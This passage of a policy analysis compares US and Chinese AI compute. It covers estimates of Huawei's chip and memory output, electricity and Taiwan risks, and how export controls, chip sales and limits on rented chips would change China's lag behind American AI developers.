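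### Why the estimates differ

Patel and colleagues expect memory to limit Huawei's AI chip production much more than processor manufacturing does. They write that SMIC's most advanced lines could process 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips need at most a third of that. Older ASML machines that China could still import can print circuits of the kind Huawei uses, and Huawei is also building its own factories. They estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough memory, but only 250,000 to 300,000 if it had to rely on Chinese memory alone.

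| Estimate | Huawei's chips | Compute relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 0.8 million in 2025, 2 million in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 5%, 4%, 2% |
| McGuire, median case | Half as many each year | under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million in 2026 | under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 in 2026 | about 0.5%, rising to 1% in 2028 |
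| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 in 2026 | about 1% |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited memory | Over 5 million in 2026 | about 17% |

The percentages for Patel and colleagues use Epoch AI's later estimate of Nvidia's output and count a 910C as 0.76 of an H100.

Epoch AI nearly agrees with Patel and colleagues on how many chips China's own HBM can support. Its total for 2026 is five or six times as high because it adds 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM and 750,000 with slower, more common memory. Patel and colleagues considered this memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei uses it in a chip designed for processing a user's input, which needs less data from memory than generating the answer. The higher chip count is therefore real, but half of those chips suit a narrower range of work.

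Under the favourable estimate, Huawei might have made over four times as much compute in 2026 as Epoch AI expects without China's memory shortage, though still only about a sixth as much as Nvidia.

More memory will help Huawei less in later years. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia had access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories could supply to Huawei, and that Nvidia's chips did 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's. Together, these give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's computing output. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, for a total advantage of about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied that year, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

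These comparisons leave out other companies on both sides. Cambricon and other Chinese makers had supplied almost 30 percent as much compute as Huawei by the end of 2025, while Google and Amazon design large numbers of chips on the American side. Processing speed also understates how useful Huawei's chips are for inference. With Chinese HBM only, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's by memory bandwidth, compared with 1 percent by processing speed. Software problems, however, can make the chips less useful than their processing speed suggests. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on its chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

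### After 2028

Chinese memory production could grow quickly at the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 12 times Epoch AI's estimate for 2028. That would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, and a smaller share of Nvidia's output in 2030.

Huawei plans to stack processors vertically in the 2030s, so that two layers of older transistors match the density of one newer layer. Most of the tools for joining the layers are outside the export controls, but defects make stacking large processors difficult. A defect rate that leaves 70 percent of small smartphone processors working would leave only 12 percent of full-size AI processors working, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a flaw. A stack needs two good pieces, so about half of the smartphone stacks would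 work but only 1 or 2 percent of the AI stacks. Huawei plans to practise on phones first and use the technique in an AI chip in 2030. Nvidia's stacked processors should arrive two years earlier and be made with a much finer process.

### Electricity

*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. New transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years. OpenAI warns that the United States can't keep its AI advantage if this "electron gap" persists, and Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power. The problem is real, although OpenAI and Musk both build data centres and would benefit from faster approvals.

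OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would need about 26 gigawatts, or 5 percent of average American electricity generation. The true figure is lower, because newer chips do more work per watt and some go to other countries. But each year's chips add new demand, and the amount they add is growing.

Huawei's output for 2026 would need only about 1 gigawatt at the same rate. Even if its chips used three times as much power for the same work, the extra demand would barely affect China's power supply. China has far more electricity than its chips can use, so more power stations would add little compute. A power shortage could slow the growth of American compute, though American companies can also install chips they own in other countries. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power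 through 2028 and thinks that energy will favour China more in the 2030s. If China overcame its chip shortage, its electricity would let it expand its compute very quickly.

### Taiwan

The American lead also depends on Taiwan, which China claims. TSMC makes the world's best chips there with equipment from the United States and its allies, so the AI Futures Project places it within the American sphere of influence. One reader objected that the group's scenario leaves out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which "all bets would be off".

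A war or blockade that stopped chip production outside China would not immediately end the American lead, because the existing chips would stay where they are. If the world had 48 million H100-equivalents at the time and China kept making 0.9 million a year, China's share of the world's stock would rise by less than 2 percentage points in the first year. But the United States could no longer count on getting most of the new chips. If production outside China did not recover and Huawei reached the optimistic rate for 2030, it could match a frozen American stock of 40 million in about three years. This comparison leaves out any factories either country builds elsewhere, and Huawei would need to keep getting foreign equipment and parts.

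### When the lead is needed

The AI Futures Project's argument depends on AI beginning to improve itself rapidly before the 2030s. The group forecasts this for 2027 and 2028, when Chinese factories will still be far behind and China's compute will depend on what it can buy, rent or smuggle. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls as poorly as in 2025, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to more equipment and components.

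Later evidence makes the first half of this forecast look more likely to be right than it did in 2025. The group warned that with weak enforcement a slight American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei still produces less than a fifth of Nvidia's output that year, so China could not close the compute gap by then without a large supply of foreign chips.

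The forecast for the 2030s is much less certain because it depends on factories that China has not built and on a stacking technique that Huawei has not yet used in an AI chip. If China and Huawei succeed, the chips the United States installed earlier will do little to preserve its lead, unless the world's stock of AI chips is growing much more slowly by then.

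## Whether export controls decide between one AI power and two

Export controls affect how long a second country must wait for very powerful AI, but they probably won't decide whether it gets there. On the figures for late 2026, strict American controls would leave China about two to five months further behind than loose ones. That difference would decide the outcome only if a lead of about a year can become permanent.

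### Amodei's argument

The best-known argument that the controls do decide the outcome comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay. It has five steps:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. Several American companies will have that many chips by then.
3. China won't be able to make enough competitive chips of its own in that time.
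4. China could still buy them, and well-enforced export controls are "the only thing" that can prevent this.
5. The controls are therefore "the most important determinant" of whether the world is unipolar or bipolar.

Amodei writes that China would be shut out "at least temporarily" without the chips, but that it is unclear whether a unipolar world would last. He also doesn't expect a bipolar world to be stable, because he thinks China could put more talent and money into military uses and draw on its larger industrial base even if the two countries had equally good AI.

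The argument also depends on Amodei's unstated assumption that nobody will find a way to build such AI with far fewer chips. Every year, better methods reduce the number of chips needed, so the assumption can hold only for a limited time.

### A country's chips or a company's

Amodei doesn't specify which chips he means by "millions of chips", but he estimates that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips of the H100's generation cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, $40 billion buys 2 million, so 2 million H100-equivalents is a reasonable reading. Reading the phrase as 2 million B300-equivalents is more demanding, because that is 2.5 times as much compute.

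He also doesn't say who has to own them. The table applies both thresholds to Pilz and Khan's projections for the end of 2026:

| Who uses the chips | B300-equivalents | H100-equivalents | Over 2 million H100s? | Over 2 million B300s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, each | 1.8 million | 4.5 million | Yes | Almost |
| All Chinese users | about 2 million | about 5 million | Yes | Borderline |
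| Chinese users, without chips rented abroad | about 1.3 million | about 3.3 million | Yes | No |
| ByteDance's Seed, the largest Chinese developer | 0.35 million | 0.9 million | No | No |

China has 2 million H100-equivalents in total, but no single Chinese company has that many. The world is already on its way to being bipolar if the 2 million can be spread across a country, but Amodei's unipolar world is still possible if a single developer needs them all. Amodei mixes the two readings in his essay, where he expects "multiple companies" in the United States to have the chips and then asks whether China will get them. The company reading makes more technical sense, because chips scattered among a dozen rivals can't train one model. China could meet the requirement on that reading by pooling its chips, but it has not visibly done so.

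On the company reading, the American monopoly would still be short. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If Seed's compute grows at that pace, it will pass 2 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2027, about 20 months after OpenAI did. Better methods would shorten the wait, because Seed would need fewer chips to build the same AI.

The threshold may be higher than Amodei thought. A single frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030, up from about 25,000 for GPT-4, according to an estimate in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. A higher threshold would delay both countries, but it would not lengthen the time between the first country reaching it and the second, as long as their stocks of chips grow at the same rate.

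### How the other steps have held up

Amodei's dates look more plausible than they did in January 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

He was also right about American companies, as the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic show, and about Chinese production, with Huawei making under 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI points out that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that China is "right behind us". Huawei's output has also depended on foreign parts. As of October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to IFP's *Should the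 US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

Amodei was too optimistic about smuggling. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but that $100 billion or even $10 billion would be hard to hide. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, puts the value of restricted chips that reached China at $10 billion. Investigators and journalists discovered the smuggling, but only after many of the chips had arrived.

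Amodei can reply that he was writing about well-enforced controls, which the United States did not have. With no smuggled chips, rented chips or H200s approved for sale by Washington, a rough calculation suggests that China might have had about 0.5 million H100-equivalents from earlier legal purchases, 0.9 million in Chinese chips made by the end of 2025, and 0.9 million from Huawei's 2026 production. China as a country would still have had "millions" of H100-equivalents, a little over 2 million in total, but American users would have had about 18 times as much compute as China, instead of 8 times. By the lag formula, if effective compute grows 16-fold a year, China would have been about 12 months behind instead of 9.

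Beijing also limits chip imports, so the claim that export controls are "the only thing" that can stop China from getting chips goes too far. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. IFP expected these bans to be brief or narrow, since Huawei couldn't meet the demand, and thought they might be a bargaining tactic to get better chips.

Money also limits Chinese developers. Anthropic itself wrote in May 2026 that they lack the revenue and capital to compete, as well as the chips. An October report listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

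Anthropic's wording has since become more careful. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" makes the claim easier to defend, because Washington can do little about China's supply of engineers or electricity.

### What selling chips would do to the ratio

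In 2025, the US government considered letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with one of the B300's two processors and half its memory, at about half the price. Selling the smaller chip does little to hold back a buyer who can connect twice as many. IFP estimated that a Chinese company would pay only about 20 percent more than an American one for a training cluster of the same power.

IFP then calculated how much new compute each country would get in 2026 under different policies. It assumed that American companies would make 6.89 million B300-equivalents and that American buyers would get three quarters of whatever didn't go to China. The resulting ratios are widely quoted, but they cover only one year's new chips. The last column converts them into national totals, on the assumption that the United States hosted 72 percent of the world's compute and China 10 percent at the start of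 the year, and that the world's stock then tripled.

| Policy in 2026 | New compute, US to China | Total compute at the end of 2026, US to China |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 to 1 | about 15 to 1 |
| No sales, but China smuggles 4 percent of American output | 11.7 to 1 | about 10 to 1 |
| B30A sales, with China taking its pre-2022 share of Nvidia's business | 4.0 to 1 | about 5 to 1 |
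| B30A sales, with heavy Chinese stockpiling | 2.4 to 1 | about 3 to 1 |
| All American chip companies sell, and China takes 45 percent | 1 to 1.1 | about 1.5 to 1 |

One year of unrestricted sales would thus not have erased the American lead, though several such years would have.

Chinese companies would also have had to pay for the chips. The 4-to-1 scenario involves about 2.3 million B30As, which at IFP's reported price of $22,500 each would cost around $51 billion, about what Alibaba planned to spend on AI over three years. The most extreme scenario would cost roughly $140 billion at the same price per unit of compute. State subsidies could cover part of the bill, but the scenarios with the largest sales show what Washington would have permitted more than what China would have bought.

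President Trump decided against allowing sales of the B30A to China, but in December 2025 he allowed sales of the H200, with case-by-case review and 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. IFP had estimated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the American advantage over China in new compute from between 21:1 and 49:1 to between 1.2:1 and 6.7:1. The ranges depend on how much China buys and on whether American companies can use the 4-bit calculations that their newer chips support.

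Expected sales were far below that. One forecast from early 2026 put China's acquisitions for the year at 320,000 B300-equivalents (90 percent range 150,000 to 600,000), about 60 percent of them from legally imported H200s. Those H200s would amount to about 190,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly a tenth of what Chinese users have at the end of 2026. If Chinese companies bought none of them, the ratio by user would be about 9 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, and the lag would grow by only two weeks. The H200 decision matters more as a precedent for later chips than for the compute it added in 2026.

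### Cutting off rented chips

Chinese developers rent about a third of their compute abroad, so the November 2026 rule on remote access could have a larger effect than the H200 licences. American export law covers the sale of chips but not the use of a computer over the internet. The new rule therefore regulates the chips in the data centre, and it applies to any customer whose headquarters or parent company is in China, wherever the customer's engineers work. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the final user is a qualifying American company. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

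If Chinese developers lost every rented chip, the American compute advantage, counted by who uses the chips, would rise from about 8 to 1 to about 12 to 1. That would add a little under two months to China's lag. Companies that depend on foreign data centres would suffer more. Moonshot, for example, reportedly expects its major releases to slow from every six months to once a year or less often. Its newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three, so Moonshot would fall about three more months behind even if each new model were as good as planned.

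Rhodium Group has estimated the longer-term effects of two policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under a strict one, it enforces controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium Group compares the compute located in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms:

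| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

With effective compute growing 16-fold a year, the choice between the two policies changes the lag in 2030 by about five months if Chinese production grows slowly, and by about two if it grows quickly. The effect is more direct on Heim's measure, the number of AI workers each country can run, where raising the compute ratio from 5 to 17 more than triples the American advantage.

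Rhodium Group thinks that Washington will probably follow neither policy consistently, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell chips to China, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has also favoured sales. They argue that export controls give Huawei a protected market, whose customers fund better chips and help to improve its software. Sales, they say, would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and bring in money for American research.

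IFP answers that Huawei lacks factories and memory, not customers. As long as Huawei sells everything it can make, an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's compute and takes no business from Huawei. Beijing can also guarantee Huawei's sales by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Anthropic points out that China's large subsidies for chipmaking began years before the controls, and cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency.

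These replies are convincing for the next few years, while a shortage of memory holds back Huawei's output. They are less convincing for the 2030s, when Chinese factories may be able to make more chips than Chinese companies would buy from them if Nvidia's were available. Suppose Huang is entirely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and a transactional policy keeps it slow. By Rhodium Group's figures, the ratio in 2030 would then be 5 to 1 under both policies, so the strict controls would have gained nothing by that date. But in 2027 the ratio would still be 12 to 1 under the strict policy, compared with 7 to 1 under the transactional one. The case for selling is therefore stronger for people who, like Huang, expect AI to develop gradually than for those who expect it to take over its own research within a year or two.

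China's dependence on American chips gives Washington some leverage, because most of the compute China will want in two years does not exist yet. But chips that have been sold keep working after the seller stops supplying new ones, while a cloud company can switch off rented chips the same day. A government that wants leverage should therefore prefer renting to selling, although a Chinese developer would still keep any model it had already trained on rented chips.

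How much American companies gain from selling chips to China depends on whether chip makers can increase production. If they can, the sales bring in extra revenue, but if memory or packaging is scarce, every chip sold to China is one that another customer doesn't get. In IFP's scenario where China's share is at its pre-2022 level, this diversion lowers the American advantage in new compute from 4.0 to 3.3. Rising rental prices in 2026 suggest that chips were scarce, in which case Nvidia could have sold most of the chips meant for China to other customers.

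### How long one power would stay alone

A lead of some months may be too short to make the world unipolar. In an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, that could make models at or near the frontier. He said whether DeepSeek stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. In 2026 DeepSeek was about eight months behind, and Moonshot and Z.ai had moved at least as close. The number of Chinese companies near the frontier has therefore grown while export controls have been in place.

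The lead in hacking that began with Mythos Preview is the best example so far of a short American monopoly. In October, Epoch AI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Those months helped defenders but didn't give the United States lasting control of the capability. A lead of that length could become permanent only if each advance in the leader's research sped up the next, which probably isn't happening yet.

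Pursuing a permanent lead might also be dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that sees a rival trying to dominate through AI will try to stop it, first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on large data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. On this view, the closer the United States comes to Amodei's "commanding and long-lasting lead", the more reason China has to sabotage American AI projects.

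Amodei's essay replies in part that the aim is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the medical and economic benefits of AI. Beijing might not believe this, and a government that fears for its security will judge a rival by its capabilities. Anthropic's other reply is that a close race is also dangerous, because companies that are level with their competitors have less time for safety testing. Both dangers are real, but chip counts can't show which is greater, because that depends on whether China would see a growing American lead as a reason to negotiate or to attack.

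Some critics reject the choice between two worlds. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* calls an American AI dystopia preferable to a Chinese one but denies that these are the only options. Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for human-level AI. If he is right, American controls deserve less credit for any unipolar world that results. But Chinese companies may have different goals from their government, and Beijing could change its own goals after seeing what American models can do.

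### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Instead of Amodei's threshold, Anthropic's 2026 paper sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead, which it says the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" if they act quickly. In the paper's good scenario for 2028, the lead is that long and still growing, and China doesn't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030.

The lag formula gives the compute ratio that such a lead would take if nothing else separated the two countries. For a lead of T years, the ratio is G^T:

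| Yearly growth of effective compute (G) | Ratio for a 12-month lead | Ratio for a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 8.6 | 9 to 1 | 74 to 1 |
| 16 | 16 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| 32 | 32 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

The paper cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. That gives a lead of 10 months at a G of 16 and 13 months at a G of 8.6. Strict controls could therefore produce a 12-month lead, but compute alone would produce a 24-month lead only if progress were much slower than most estimates suggest.

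Besides restricting compute, Anthropic wants to stop distillation. Distillation may explain why most measurements from 2026 put Chinese models only four to eight months behind, when the formula predicts about nine. If it accounts for the whole difference, ending it would lengthen the lag by one to five months, but only to about nine. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance. These would slow Huawei's growth, so they would mostly affect the ratio near the end of the decade. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict remote access, but the Senate had not acted by May. The November rule now does much of what Anthropic wanted on remote access.

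The rest of the lead would have to come from AI that does research. An eight-month lead in models may make American AI systems about six times as efficient at running experiments as Chinese ones. Multiplied by an elevenfold advantage in chips, that gives a combined advantage of almost 70 to 1, which the formula converts into a lead of 18 months at a G of 16. This estimate is generous because better AI researchers save compute on experiments but not on the final training run. It also assumes that Chinese developers can't use American models for their own research, though the paper says they now do.

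Anthropic also expects progress to accelerate, which would make a lead of a given number of months harder to keep. If effective compute grew 256-fold a year, a 12-month lead would require 256 times as much effective compute as a rival has, and a 24-month lead about 65,000 times as much. Export controls can't produce an advantage that large, although a much shorter lead might be worth just as much if progress were that fast.

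Amodei's more recent proposal would reduce the lead. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. If American effective compute grew fourfold in a year instead of 16-fold, while China's kept growing 16-fold, an eightfold American advantage would shrink to twofold. Even the 16-to-1 ratio needed for a 12-month lead would shrink to 4 to 1. China would probably slow down somewhat as well, because part of its progress comes from learning American methods.
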